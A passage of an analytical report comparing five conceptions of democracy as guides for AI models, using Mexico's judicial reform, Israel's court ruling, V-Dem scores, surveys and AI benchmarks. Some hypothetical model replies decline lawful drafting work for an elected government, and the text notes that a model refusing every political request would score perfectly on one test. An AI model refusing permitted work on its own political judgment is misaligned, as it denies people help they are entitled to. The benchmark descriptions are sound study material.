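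The amendment introduced popular elections for lower judges, who had been chosen by competitive exam, and for Supreme Court justices, whom the president had nominated. It cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. Lower judges used to serve until retirement. They now serve nine-year terms and can run again, and a new disciplinary tribunal can remove them.

Most of the people OEA interviewed agreed that the courts needed reform. Supporters said electing judges would help cure nepotism, secrecy and corruption, and give citizens some control over them. They stressed that the reform had followed every legal step and that voters had endorsed it in 2024. Even some candidates who disliked the idea told the observers that it had given them a chance at posts they could hardly have reached before.

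Opponents said Congress had left no time for an honest debate. They expected elected judges to be worse at checking the government and protecting minorities, and they expected judges seeking reelection to rule as the public wished. Brewer, in *The Road to the Judicial Elections in Mexico*, also warned that the system could entrench "punitive populism", in which judges hand out harsh sentences because the public likes them.

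The size of the majority behind the reform is also debatable. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* explains that Morena and its two allies won more than half of the votes in 2024 but less than two-thirds. Under the constitution, a party's share of seats in the lower house may exceed its share of votes by at most eight percentage points. The rule applies to each party separately, so the three parties could divide their winning candidates among themselves and together exceed their vote share by more than twice that margin. The electoral authorities accepted this. In the Senate, defectors supplied the votes the coalition lacked.

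A majoritarian has less reason to object to this than a liberal constitutionalist does, because simple majority rule wouldn't have required a two-thirds majority, and this coalition, unlike Orbán's in 2014, had won most of the votes. For the liberal constitutionalist, the two-thirds rule is one of the limits on power.

### Five replies to an official

Suppose an official in López Obrador's legal office asks a model in August 2024 for help with an amendment that would put every judgeship to a popular vote and end the terms of sitting judges. The president, Congress and the Supreme Court would each name a committee to select the candidates. The official says that the courts are corrupt and that voters have just backed the plan.

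The minimalist model would help with most of it:

> I've drafted the articles on the trial and appeal courts. I left out the electoral tribunal because its judges rule on disputed elections, and your party would control two of the three committees that pick the candidates. If you lose the next presidential election, the winner will need a tribunal that is independent of your party. Voters and Congress can debate the rest, and I can summarize the arguments for them.

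The liberal-constitutional model would decline:

> I won't draft this version. It removes every judge at once, including those who ruled against the president, and gives him and his majority in Congress most of the control over who can replace them. I can help you fight corruption with anonymous exams, a ban on hiring relatives and public declarations of judges' assets. I could also draft elections for some posts if an independent body screened the candidates and sitting judges finished their terms. If you think I've misjudged the plan, you can ask for a person to review my refusal.

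The majoritarian model would draft the whole amendment:

> The draft is attached. It needs approval from two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of the state legislatures. I haven't added anything that would make it harder for a later Congress to reverse. However, elected judges may feel freer to overrule Congress than unelected ones. If you want Congress to have the last word, limiting the courts' power to strike down laws would do more than changing how judges are chosen.

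The deliberative model would draft it too, but would object to the timetable:

> I've attached a draft and the strongest case against it, which your side will have to answer. I'd ask you to publish both well before the vote. You say that judges hire their relatives, so I'd also release the figures for your opponents to check. I'd put fewer posts on each ballot, because nobody can compare hundreds of candidates. I can prepare material for public hearings, but I won't help you plan a schedule that gets this through before critics have read it.

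The participatory model would want citizens to do more than vote:

> Here is a draft. Under the plan you describe, citizens can only choose from lists drawn up by committees. I've added a stage where anyone can object to a candidate, and I've given panels of randomly chosen citizens a share in the screening. Before Congress votes, you could ask a citizens' assembly whether people want to elect judges at all. I can also write a plain guide to what each court does.

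Under four of the five models, the official would get something to use, but the models' conditions conflict. The liberal-constitutional model requires independent experts to screen the candidates, while the participatory model requires ordinary citizens to share in the screening.

### How the results would change the replies

Mexicans voted on June 1, 2025, for 881 federal judges and about 1,800 state judges. About 13 percent of eligible voters took part, compared with 60.9 percent in 2024. Newsday's *Election observers voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial elections* (2025) reports that more than 10 percent of the ballots were blank or invalid. The result was still binding. AS/COA's *Six Facts to Understand Mexico's 2025 Judicial Elections* (2025) notes that no minimum turnout applied and that Sheinbaum alone won almost three times as many votes in 2024 as there were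 voters in this election.

Turnout matters most to the participatory model, but its reply should depend on why people stayed away. Voters at the polling stations OEA visited typically needed 10 to 20 minutes to fill in their ballots, and candidates could not buy advertising. If these were the main obstacles, the model would recommend a simpler ballot and better information. If most Mexicans don't want to choose judges, it should advise the government to abandon judicial elections. The turnout figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, or show how many people were following opponents' calls for a boycott. The majoritarian model's reply wouldn't change, because under the majoritarian conception the 2024 election gave Congress the authority to pass the reform.

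The screening of candidates would affect the liberal-constitutional and deliberative replies. The Supreme Court's committee planned a written legal exam but stopped work when a judge ordered it to suspend the process. The president's committee checked documents and held interviews, some shorter than ten minutes, and Congress's committee also asked for a short essay, so nobody on the ballot had passed a thorough legal exam. After the lists were final, leaders of both chambers asked the electoral authority to remove 26 candidates over alleged links to criminal groups, but the authority said it had no power to do so.

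OEA recommends anonymous exams and a single screening body separate from all three branches of government. These measures could resolve the liberal-constitutional objection to the screening, but not the objection to removing every sitting judge. They would also reduce the deliberative concern that voters had no sound basis for comparing candidates.

It matters under both the minimalist and the liberal-constitutional models whether the governing party gained control. Parties were not allowed to campaign, but people handed out "cheat sheets" telling voters whom to choose, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on them. The president's committee had nominated six of the nine, and López Obrador had appointed the other three to the previous court. OEA concluded that this raised reasonable doubts about the court's independence. Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted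 in first-ever judicial elections* (2025) cites an exit poll at 40 polling places in which only 54 percent of voters backed candidates seen as sympathetic to Morena. But Mexico News Daily later reported that every winner was affiliated with the party, seen as sympathetic to it or at least tacitly supported by it.

This evidence supports the liberal-constitutional model's refusal, but it isn't conclusive. The previous court also had several López Obrador appointees, and it still annulled his measures. The new judges' rulings will be better evidence than their nominations. José Ramón Cossío, a former justice, similarly said in September 2026 that the elected judges had not yet earned legitimacy and could do so only through their judgments (Rodríguez, 2026, *A un año de elección judicial*).

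The observers advised other countries in the region not to copy Mexico's model. Sheinbaum, who had called the vote a success, replied that they could comment on how it went but not on how Mexicans had decided to choose their judges, according to Jalisco TV. She is partly right, since observation can't show whether a country ought to elect its judges. But observers can establish whether the candidates passed an exam, which matters to anyone deciding whether to support the reform.

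Her government has since changed much of the system. *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028* (Ruiz Rubio, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since June 2026 moved the next judicial election from 2027 to June 2028 and changed the ballots, the counting and the selection of candidates. Chambers' *Constitutional reform proposal for the judicial branch* describes a new commission that would set common standards and knowledge exams, though the proposal left the details for later. These changes answer some of the objections about screening but do nothing for the judges who lost their posts in 2025.

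### The Israeli Supreme Court and its own powers

Unlike Mexico, which changed who its judges are, Israel's government tried to limit judges' powers. Israel has no single constitution. Its Basic Laws serve as constitutional chapters, and its parliament, the Knesset, can pass them without any special procedure. In 2023, the governing coalition amended a Basic Law to stop all courts from overturning decisions by the government or a minister for being unreasonable.

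This amendment limited the review of ministers' decisions but not of laws, so it was narrower than the court bill. Waldron accepts that courts may hold ministers to the law, which makes the majoritarian case for the amendment weaker than it looks. But when the Supreme Court struck the amendment down on January 1, 2024, it overruled parliament on a constitutional text, which majoritarians strongly object to.

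*Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset* (Sharon, 2024) summarizes the opinions of all fifteen justices. Twelve held that the court can review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and eight voted to void this one. The eight found that it did unprecedented harm to the separation of powers and the rule of law because it covered every ministerial decision, even capricious ones. Esther Hayut, the court's president, wrote that Israel has no other effective check on a government that also controls the legislature. Justice Ofer Grosskopf argued that such a large constitutional change needs broad agreement, and the coalition had passed this one without any opposition votes.

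Justice Noam Sohlberg's dissent is close to the majoritarian conception. He wrote that limiting the Knesset's power over Basic Laws annuls the sovereignty that the people exercise through their elected representatives. Justice David Mintz added that the court had a conflict of interest because it was ruling on its own powers. Yariv Levin, the justice minister who designed the reform, accused the judges of seizing "all the authorities that in a democracy are divided between the three branches", as quoted in JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court strikes down key component of proposed judicial reforms* (2024).

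Justice Khaled Kabub wrote that the Knesset could not extend its own four-year term without special circumstances, even if all 120 members voted for the extension and called it a Basic Law. Even a minimalist should accept this limit. Mexico now lacks this protection because in October 2024 Congress barred the courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. A coalition large enough to amend the constitution could therefore postpone elections, and no court could stop it. A minimalist model that had helped with the rest of the Mexican reform should refuse to help with the ban on review unless the ban exempted election rules.

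Israel's government continued its conflict with the courts. In March 2025 it gave politicians more weight in choosing judges, and in July 2026 it said it would not honor a ruling about a broadcasting council (Bandel, 2026, *Israel’s constitutional crisis deepens as 10 explosive petitions await High Court rulings*). On October 27, 2026, its bloc won only 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats. The parties that won the other 67 began advancing bills to repeal its judicial overhaul laws before they had formed a government (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*). Levin called the repeal of the 2025 law corrupt because it would return the bar association's representatives to the committee that selects judges. The bill passed its first reading 60 to 4 on November 30 and needs two more votes to become law (The Jerusalem Post, *Bill to repeal Judicial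 Selection Committee changes passes first reading*).

Majoritarians think the system works as it should when one majority changes the rules, voters replace it, and the next majority changes the rules back. A majoritarian model would have drafted both the 2025 law and its repeal. A liberal-constitutional model would probably have refused to draft the 2025 law but would now help repeal it. It would be applying the same principle both times, but Levin's supporters would see a foreign company's product helping their opponents and not them.

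### Disagreements about facts and about values

The Israeli ruling involved both kinds of disagreement. Four justices agreed with the eight that the court may void a Basic Law that destroys the core of democracy, but they didn't think this one did. Three of the four thought judges could read the amendment narrowly and still overturn capricious decisions, and the fourth expected it to weaken judicial review without making it ineffective. IDI's *What Was the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that this is why twelve justices accepted the court's power but only eight voted to void the amendment. The four and the eight disagreed largely about what the amendment meant and what it would do, and some years of experience with it could have narrowed that gap. Sohlberg disagreed with the majority about who should have the final say, which no experience with the amendment would have settled.

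The Mexican dispute divides in a similar way. If by 2035 the elected judges have ruled against the government as often as their predecessors did, the liberal-constitutional model should help another country draft a similar reform, or at least object much less. If the elected judges have hardly ever ruled against the government, the model's refusal will look right. Neither result should change the majoritarian model's answer, which was based on the right of Mexico's elected representatives to decide, not on a prediction that elected judges would be more independent.

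A model asked about either reform should keep these two parts separate. It can report that about 13 percent voted and that no candidate passed a thorough exam, whichever side this helps. Whether a majority may do without an independent court is a different kind of question, and the model shouldn't present its answer as one of the observers' findings.

### True messages and unlawful protests

The disagreement about tailored messages is almost entirely about values. The deliberative model would refuse to write the 40,000 true messages and the minimalist model would write them, however much or little tailoring added to their persuasive power. Other facts would change some models' answers. If the messages made their readers less likely to vote, the minimalist model would refuse too. If the campaign had chosen each message from stolen medical records, the liberal-constitutional model would refuse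 in order to protect the voters' privacy.

Facts matter more to the dispute about breaking the law. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defended civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent appeal to the majority's sense of justice, but mainly against serious violations of basic liberties, and usually after lawful appeals have failed. The ban on the sect meets that standard, but the closing of a branch library doesn't. A liberal-constitutional model could therefore refuse to plan the library sit-in but help the sect hold a forbidden service. The deliberative model might move from "contested" to "help" if the council had refused to hear anyone at all. The majoritarian model would probably still refuse because residents can vote out a council that doesn't listen, and its disagreement with the deliberative model here is about values.

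Mexico's reform is a harder case than the library. On September 10, 2024, while the Senate was debating the amendment, opponents occupied part of its building and forced the senators to move their session. The participatory model would refuse to help plan this, even if it gave weight to how little time opponents had been given to object, because the occupation kept elected representatives from debating. But the lower house had also defied the law that month, by voting on the amendment after a judge ordered Congress to halt the debate. A majoritarian model could defend that vote by arguing that one judge should not stop a legislature from debating, but it would then be helping one side disobey a court order while telling the other side to obey the law.

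## Whether citizens and researchers share a common core

A developer might avoid choosing between the conceptions by building a model on what they have in common. There is some overlap, since all five models refused to give voters a false polling date or to help a minister close critical newspapers. A mandate could rely on this overlap only if it is large enough to be useful and people outside political theory also accept it. Researchers who measure democracy have faced the same problem, and survey researchers have asked people in dozens of countries what makes a country democratic.

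### How V-Dem scores democracy

V-Dem, based in Gothenburg, Sweden, scores 179 countries on five indices, each running from 0 to 1. For most questions, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media, it collects ratings from several experts on the country and combines them with a statistical model. V-Dem (2026) lists what goes into each index:

- The electoral index covers elected officials, clean elections, the share of people who can vote, freedom of association and freedom of expression. It follows Dahl's idea of polyarchy.
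- The liberal index adds individual liberty, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive.
- The participatory index adds civil society groups, referendums, and elected local and regional governments.
- The deliberative index adds whether leaders give reasons, appeal to the common good, respect counterarguments and consult widely.
- The egalitarian index adds whether social groups have equal protection, resources and access to power.

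These indices match the report's five conceptions only loosely. The electoral index is broader than a strict minimalist would like, since it gives free expression and the media as much weight as clean elections. The participatory index leaves out workplaces, which matter most to Pateman. The liberal index "judges the quality of democracy by the limits placed on government", according to V-Dem's description, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026). But its items on courts cover only whether judges are independent and whether the executive obeys them and the constitution. They don't cover the power to strike down laws, so the court bill would not directly lower a country's liberal score.

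For the liberal index, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, give this formula:

0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*

Here *E* is the electoral index and *L* is the liberal component, which measures only what the liberal index adds to the electoral one. The first two terms let strength in one make up for weakness in the other. The third term has as much weight as the first two together and is large only when a country does well on both. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would score 0.5 on the liberal index.

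Suppose two countries hold equally good elections, but judges and legislators restrain the government much more in Country A than in Country B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral index, *E* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Liberal component, *L* | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 × *E*^1.585 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 × *L* | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L* | 0.316 | 0.176 |
| Liberal index | 0.72 | 0.48 |

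A gap of 0.4 in the liberal component becomes a gap of 0.24 in the index. If both countries had an electoral score of 0.2, the gap in the index would be about 0.12, because this formula gives less weight to courts and rights when elections are bad.

V-Dem uses the same formula for the participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices, with a different component in place of *L*. Coppedge and colleagues include the electoral score in all of them because they "would not call a regime without elections 'democratic' in any sense". They point out that each tradition considers elections necessary but insufficient. Requiring elections is a decision about how to use the word "democratic", and Gallie would have questioned it, because he didn't think every democracy needed a way to vote its government out. V-Dem's researchers built the electoral core into all five indices, so its presence there is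 only weak evidence that democracy has such a core.

V-Dem's researchers could not find a coherent and defensible way to fully measure majoritarian democracy. A model that relied on V-Dem's scores would therefore lack a score for one of the five conceptions, as would a test that had language models rate countries on V-Dem's questions.

### "Is this country a democracy?"

For 2025, V-Dem ranked the United States 46th of 179 countries on the electoral index, with a score of 0.74, and 51st on the liberal index, with 0.57. A model could easily overstate the importance of either difference. The five-place gap is small given the uncertainty in the scores, which V-Dem puts at 0.69 to 0.79 for the electoral index and 0.51 to 0.62 for the liberal one. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because a country with an electoral score of 0.74 would get only 0.72 on the liberal index even if its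 liberal component were perfect.

The change over one year is better evidence. In 2024, the country's liberal score was 0.75, which ranked 20th, and its electoral score was 0.84, both above the 2025 ranges. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year fall in the liberal index. Experts reported weaker oversight of the executive, more government efforts to censor the media, and less academic and cultural freedom. They reported little or no change in who could vote or how elections were run, but they score elections only in election years, so those ratings still describe 2024.

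The formula implies that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to about 0.74, which accounts for roughly half of the drop in the liberal index. The other half came from the electoral score, which fell mainly because of its items on expression and the media. The electoral index therefore showed a large decline in a year without a national election. Someone who thinks democracy means only that voters can remove the government could accept every expert's rating without thinking that the country had become much less democratic.

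V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for more than 50 years. A liberal constitutionalist would take that seriously, and a majoritarian might be more troubled by features that V-Dem's indices barely reflect. California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, and unelected justices can strike down acts of Congress. These features are old, so on the majoritarian conception American democracy may not have changed much in 2025, except where the president bypassed Congress.

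If a user asked whether the United States is a democracy, a model could answer:

> Yes, in the sense that voters choose their leaders in competitive elections. But V-Dem, which surveys experts, found that the United States became much less democratic in 2025 because checks on the president and protections for the media weakened. The country ranked 46th of 179 for electoral democracy and 51st for liberal democracy, which also counts courts and individual rights. Those scores don't cover the congressional elections of November 2026. If you care most about majority rule, you might worry more about the Senate, where small states have as many votes as large ones.

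People who hold any of the five conceptions could accept most of this reply, because it ties each judgment to a standard. A reply that said only that democracy is a contested concept would be worse, since the user would learn nothing about the country. The model should also say whose ratings it is using. About 85 percent of V-Dem's experts are academics, and if they share a political outlook, averaging more of their ratings won't correct for it. But users can check many of the underlying claims, such as whether Congress investigated the president.

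Whether a country is a democracy is harder to answer with yes or no for India. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem counts India among the world's autocracies. In India's 2024 election, however, the governing party lost its majority and had to rely on coalition partners. A minimalist could reasonably call that a democracy, though someone who puts more weight on press freedom could reasonably disagree. A model should report the classification, the election result and the reason they seem to conflict, rather than open with "yes" or "no". International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring several attributes of democracy separately and giving no overall score.

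For a country that holds no national elections, all five conceptions give the same answer, and the model should simply say no.

### What people call democratic

In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy* (*Science*, 2024), Chu, Williamson and Yeung surveyed 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Each person saw descriptions of three pairs of imaginary countries and picked the more democratic country in each pair. The descriptions covered nine features, and the researchers varied each at random so they could separate features that usually go together in real countries, such as fair elections and free speech.

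The table compares the two extremes of each feature, such as free and fair elections against none. The effect is the percentage-point increase in a country's chance of being picked.

| Feature | Average effect | Range across the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | 17 | 13 to 20 |
| Strong protection of civil liberties | 16 | 13 to 21 |
| Equal rights for men and women | 14 | 8 to 19 |
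| Economic equality between rich and poor | 10 | 6 to 14 |
| Politicians who frequently follow the majority | 10 | not given |
| A leader who must respect the legislature and courts | not given | 7 to 14 |

Elections and liberties mattered more than frequent direct votes on policy, the influence of experts and citizens' obedience to the government. This emphasis was similar among young and old, left and right, and even between people who preferred Chinese leadership of the world and those who preferred American leadership.

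This is good evidence of a shared core, but people don't treat the core as a strict requirement. An effect of 17 points implies that respondents still chose a country with no elections as the more democratic one in about two of every five of its comparisons, though in a third of all its comparisons the other country had no elections either. For some people, equal rights for men and women or a smaller gap between rich and poor could evidently outweigh the lack of elections. Chu and colleagues also didn't survey anyone in South America or sub-Saharan Africa, or in a country as closed as China.

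The European Social Survey used a simpler method in 30 countries. It asked people to rate how important various things are for democracy, from 0 to 10. The European Social Survey's *Understandings and Evaluations of Democracy* (2023) compares answers from 2012–13 and 2020–22:

| Feature | 2012–13 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Courts treat everyone the same | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| National elections are free and fair | 9.0 | 9.0 |
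| The media can criticize the government | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| The government protects everyone against poverty | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Minority groups have their rights protected | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Citizens have the final say in referendums | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| The government reduces income differences | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The ratings for elections and equal treatment, the top two, didn't change over a decade that included a recession, a refugee crisis and a pandemic. Ratings for referendums fell in nearly every country, possibly because of Brexit, and concern about incomes fell as the recession ended. People's views of referendums and welfare seem to depend more on recent events than their views of elections and equal treatment do.

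One weakness of ratings is that they don't make people choose between items. In the later round, people rated the statement that nobody can stop the will of the people fairly highly, though lower than the liberal items. A person can rate both that statement and minority rights highly without noticing that they conflict.

### People who include army rule

Welzel and Kirsch's *Democracy Misunderstood* (2017) is less reassuring. They examined why 80 to 90 percent of people had expressed support for democracy in undemocratic countries such as Zimbabwe, Azerbaijan and Morocco. They used the World Values Survey of 2010–14, in which about 75,000 people rated how essential nine features were to democracy, from 1 (not essential) to 10 (essential). Three of the features were authoritarian: unchecked power for religious authorities, unchecked power for the army, and people obeying their rulers.

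People who considered free elections essential were not much less likely than others to consider the authoritarian items essential too. Agreement with these items also varied more between countries than agreement with the liberal ones, and it was most common in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa. Welzel and Kirsch concluded that where people widely support democracy but don't have it, most of them misunderstand it in authoritarian ways. The published article, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), makes a weaker claim, that people understand democracy "in ambiguous ways" that mix liberal and authoritarian ideas.

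Chu and colleagues found little sign of authoritarian definitions, even in Egypt and Thailand. The method probably explains part of the difference. People who rate items one at a time can approve of both elections and obedience, while people choosing between two countries must decide which matters more. Some people might also take "obey their rulers" to mean little more than obeying the law. But Chu and colleagues didn't include clerical or military power among their nine features, so their results can't show that people reject those as parts of democracy. The two studies are compatible if most people put elections first and some would add an army that steps in when politicians fail.

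### Elections without constraints

The newest large study, *Elections Without Constraints* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026), covers much more of the world. It recruited 35,281 people in 32 countries, half of them autocracies, through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants compared imaginary countries, rated how democratic each one was, and chose where they would rather live. Free and fair elections made people 16 points more likely to choose a country, and a prosperous economy 15 points. Free speech mattered slightly less, and limits on the leader's power much less. Participants also gave those limits little weight when rating how democratic a country was.

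The sample overrepresents educated and politically interested people in some countries, but the main results were similar across demographic groups. Asking people where they would prefer to live is also different from asking them what democracy means, since someone can recognize a country as democratic and still prefer a richer one. *Are people willing to trade away democracy for desirable outcomes*, a study of the same six countries as Chu and colleagues' experiment, reports that many people would give up elections to escape a dangerous society but not to become wealthy. Neundorf and colleagues, by contrast, found that crime had no clear effect. Researchers evidently know less about what people would give up democracy for than about what they call democratic.

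These studies provide evidence for a common core of competitive elections and basic civil liberties. A mandate based on that core could justify an AI's refusal to help cancel an election, jail critics or let a minister license newspapers at will. The mandate would also have public support in some countries whose governments claim that their citizens mean something else by democracy.

The agreement is partly verbal, though. Almost nobody favors unfair elections, and this evidence doesn't show that people agree about what makes an election fair. Mexicans who value fair elections could still disagree about whether Morena's coalition deserved two-thirds of the seats with less than two-thirds of the votes. Chu and colleagues say researchers should study this next.

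The core also doesn't cover the court bill. "Courts treat everyone the same" got the highest rating in Europe, but Waldron could give it a 10 too, since it is about fair trials, not who has the last word on laws. The two experiments covered limits on a leader, not on a legislature. These surveys therefore don't give a developer evidence for or against judicial review.

Disagreement about checks on power also has practical effects. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* reports an experiment in Poland in which people less attached to liberal norms were more tolerant of candidates who violated democratic standards. If an AI model explained why oversight matters, some people would say it was helping some voters recognize a violation, while others would say it was pressing a liberal conception of democracy on people who don't share it.

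### Why popularity doesn't settle it

Surveys can help to interpret a rule that uses the word "democracy" without defining it, because what most people mean by the word is reasonable evidence of what the rule requires. Anthropic likewise intends many ethical terms in its constitution to have their normal meaning. But surveys can't establish whether a conception of democracy is correct. In a 1959 referendum in which only men could vote, about two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected votes for women, and their agreement didn't make it democratic to exclude half the adult population.

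Using popularity to decide what counts as part of democracy would also have strange results. Europeans rated protection against poverty, at 8.4, above minority rights. A model that followed these ratings would object more strongly to a cut in unemployment benefits than to a ban on a small sect's worship. People may be right that poverty makes it harder to be an equal citizen, and V-Dem's egalitarian index reflects a serious tradition of thought to that effect. But the argument for including protection against poverty depends on poverty's effects, not on how highly people rate it.

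Letting the most common opinion decide what democracy is would also be circular, because a developer who did so must already think that majorities should settle such questions, which is close to the majoritarian conception. A deliberative theorist would want to know what people thought after hearing the arguments. Pateman would expect their views to change once they had some practice in governing. Dworkin would say that a majority can be wrong about the conditions that give its votes authority.

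The low ratings for checks and balances deserve particular caution. According to *Understanding Democracy* (2007), most people define democracy by the freedoms it gives them rather than by its institutions. They may care about an election without having considered who would stop a parliament from canceling it. Justice Kabub's argument that the Knesset can't simply extend its own term gives them a reason to value a court with power over election rules, even if they have no opinion about judicial review in general. The argument starts from something nearly everyone accepts and could persuade someone who rated checks on power low, but it offers much less support for a court that strikes down an abortion law.

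## What current models and tests already assume

In most of the countries surveyed, people count elections and basic liberties as democratic, and researchers have recently tested whether language models do too. They have asked models to help dictators, fill in personality tests, score countries and write protest flyers. The models usually favor democracy, some much more reliably than others. But these tests are little help in identifying which conception of democracy a model follows, because nearly all of them compare democracy with dictatorship, and the five conceptions differ little on that comparison.

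### Requests from would-be dictators

*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) reported how five models responded to 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian rulers. Hall looked for requests that would give someone undue control over other people, such as requests for a system to track protest organizers, a disinformation campaign, or a way for an AI company to find and target its critics. AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5, and none graded its own. A 4 or 5 counted as resistance.

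Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 helped with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. Hall also wrote harder versions that concealed the request's purpose to different degrees, and all five models helped with almost all of the hardest ones.

Hall has since extended the test. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post, lists the scores of 20 models as of July 20, 2026, on 103 held-out scenarios, which developers should not have been able to train on. These are eight of them:

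| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

These percentages combine direct and concealed requests, so they partly measure how well a model detects the purpose of a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 could apply the same conception of democracy and still score 38 points apart. Models also gain points only by resisting, so one that refused every political request would score 100 percent. *Blind Refusal* avoided this problem by including requests about just rules as well as unjust ones.

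In one of Hall's original scenarios, which resembles the court bill, the user wants a court reform that eliminates judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary", and Grok 4 designed one. This request doesn't divide the five conceptions, because Waldron also wants courts to be independent and no conception supports deceiving the public about what a reform does. An openly debated bill to end judicial review would divide them, and a tester who included it would have to decide whether a model that drafted the bill had failed.

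Hall acknowledges that someone has to make such decisions. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary ministry or a repressive one, and Hall takes seriously the objection that private companies shouldn't dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. Hall answers that models should at least be able to recognize what they are building, while democratic, regulatory and contractual rules determine when they should act on that recognition. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify what a model should recognize as undemocratic.

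Anthropic now uses the test to train and evaluate Claude under a more specific name, "Undermining liberal democracy", according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. The name appears as a heading in the May system card (a report on a model's tests before release) for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026). Hall thinks the new name is arguably clearer. It is also broader, because a government can undermine liberal democracy without becoming a dictatorship, as Orbán's did. If Anthropic adds scenarios to fit the new name, it may train Claude to treat the liberal-constitutional conception as the definition of democracy.

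According to Free Systems, Anthropic's results showed Opus 4.8 improving on earlier models. But on the held-out scenarios in July, Opus 4.8 scored slightly below Opus 4.7, which reached 88.3 percent. The difference is two scenarios out of 103, so it doesn't show that the training failed, but it is a reason to keep some scenarios secret, as Hall recommends.

### What counts as social harm

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SocialHarmBench*, wrote a larger set of harmful requests, 585 in all, covering 34 countries and events from the 1830s to the present. They sorted them into seven domains:

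| Domain | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights violations | 102 | Coordinating forced sterilization |
| Surveillance | 98 | Infiltrating political groups with fake online personas |
| Censorship | 87 | Inventing citizens who endorse the government |
| Political manipulation | 81 | Sabotaging a rival party from inside |
| War crimes | 79 | Planning attacks on civilian factories |
| Propaganda | 74 | Posters that equate dissent with treason |
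| Historical revisionism | 64 | A fake photograph of a rival's ancestors collaborating with an oppressor |

Pandey and colleagues define harm as a violation of international human rights norms and democratic principles, and their domains of harm are inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their definition therefore starts from rights, as the liberal-constitutional conception does. Election interference shares one domain with other political manipulation, and that domain makes up less than 14 percent of the requests. Many of the other requests concern acts that would be just as wrong in a monarchy. A model that refuses to plan attacks on civilians shows some respect for human rights, but the refusal doesn't show whether its responses depend on who governs.

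The test does reveal large differences between models, although all these models are now old. According to one of its two automated graders, Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled none of the requests for political manipulation, GPT-4o fulfilled 2.5 percent and the small open model Mistral-7B fulfilled 49 percent. Most of the models fulfilled a larger share of the requests for historical revisionism, including GPT-4o, which fulfilled 28 percent.

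Pandey and colleagues left out what they call dual-intent requests, which someone could plausibly make for good or bad reasons. This makes the grading more reliable, because almost everyone would agree that a model should refuse the remaining requests. But it also removes the cases that would distinguish the five conceptions. The court bill is clearly a dual-intent request, and so is a batch of true campaign messages. *Blind Refusal* similarly filtered out disputed cases.

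Among the published examples, one of the 116 requests for opinions comes closest to a real dispute. It asks whether a government may censor scientific data about an environmental disaster to prevent panic. Most deliberative and liberal-constitutional theorists would say no. A majoritarian might also dislike the idea but want parliament to decide. A model that set out both positions could therefore be following a conception of democracy rather than giving in to an authoritarian user.

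### Questionnaires written for people

Other researchers give models the questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters use on people. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) began with the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that Theodor Adorno and others published in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. Eight models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, in English and in Mandarin.

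In English, the models mostly disagreed with the statements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average, 1.89. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically clear for only four. Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86 in Mandarin, above the midpoint of 3.5 and about equal to the average for people in the 1950s.

The F-scale (the F stands for fascism) is a weaker measure of attitudes to democracy than its name suggests. One of its statements says that a country most needs a few devoted leaders, "more than laws and political programs". Schumpeter thought leadership was central to democracy, so someone who shared his view could partly agree and still insist that voters choose the leaders. Other statements are about teaching children obedience or punishing insults to honor, so a strict parent who always votes could score fairly high.

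The same researchers then had the models rate the current leaders of 197 countries, using 39 questions adapted from American and European opinion polls. Scores run from −1 (unfavorable) to 1 (favorable). In English, every model rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, by 0.14 to 0.24 on average. In Mandarin, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.05 for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.15 to 0.10 for GPT-4o. It did not shrink for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 3 Beta, though Grok's scores are less reliable because it often declined to answer.

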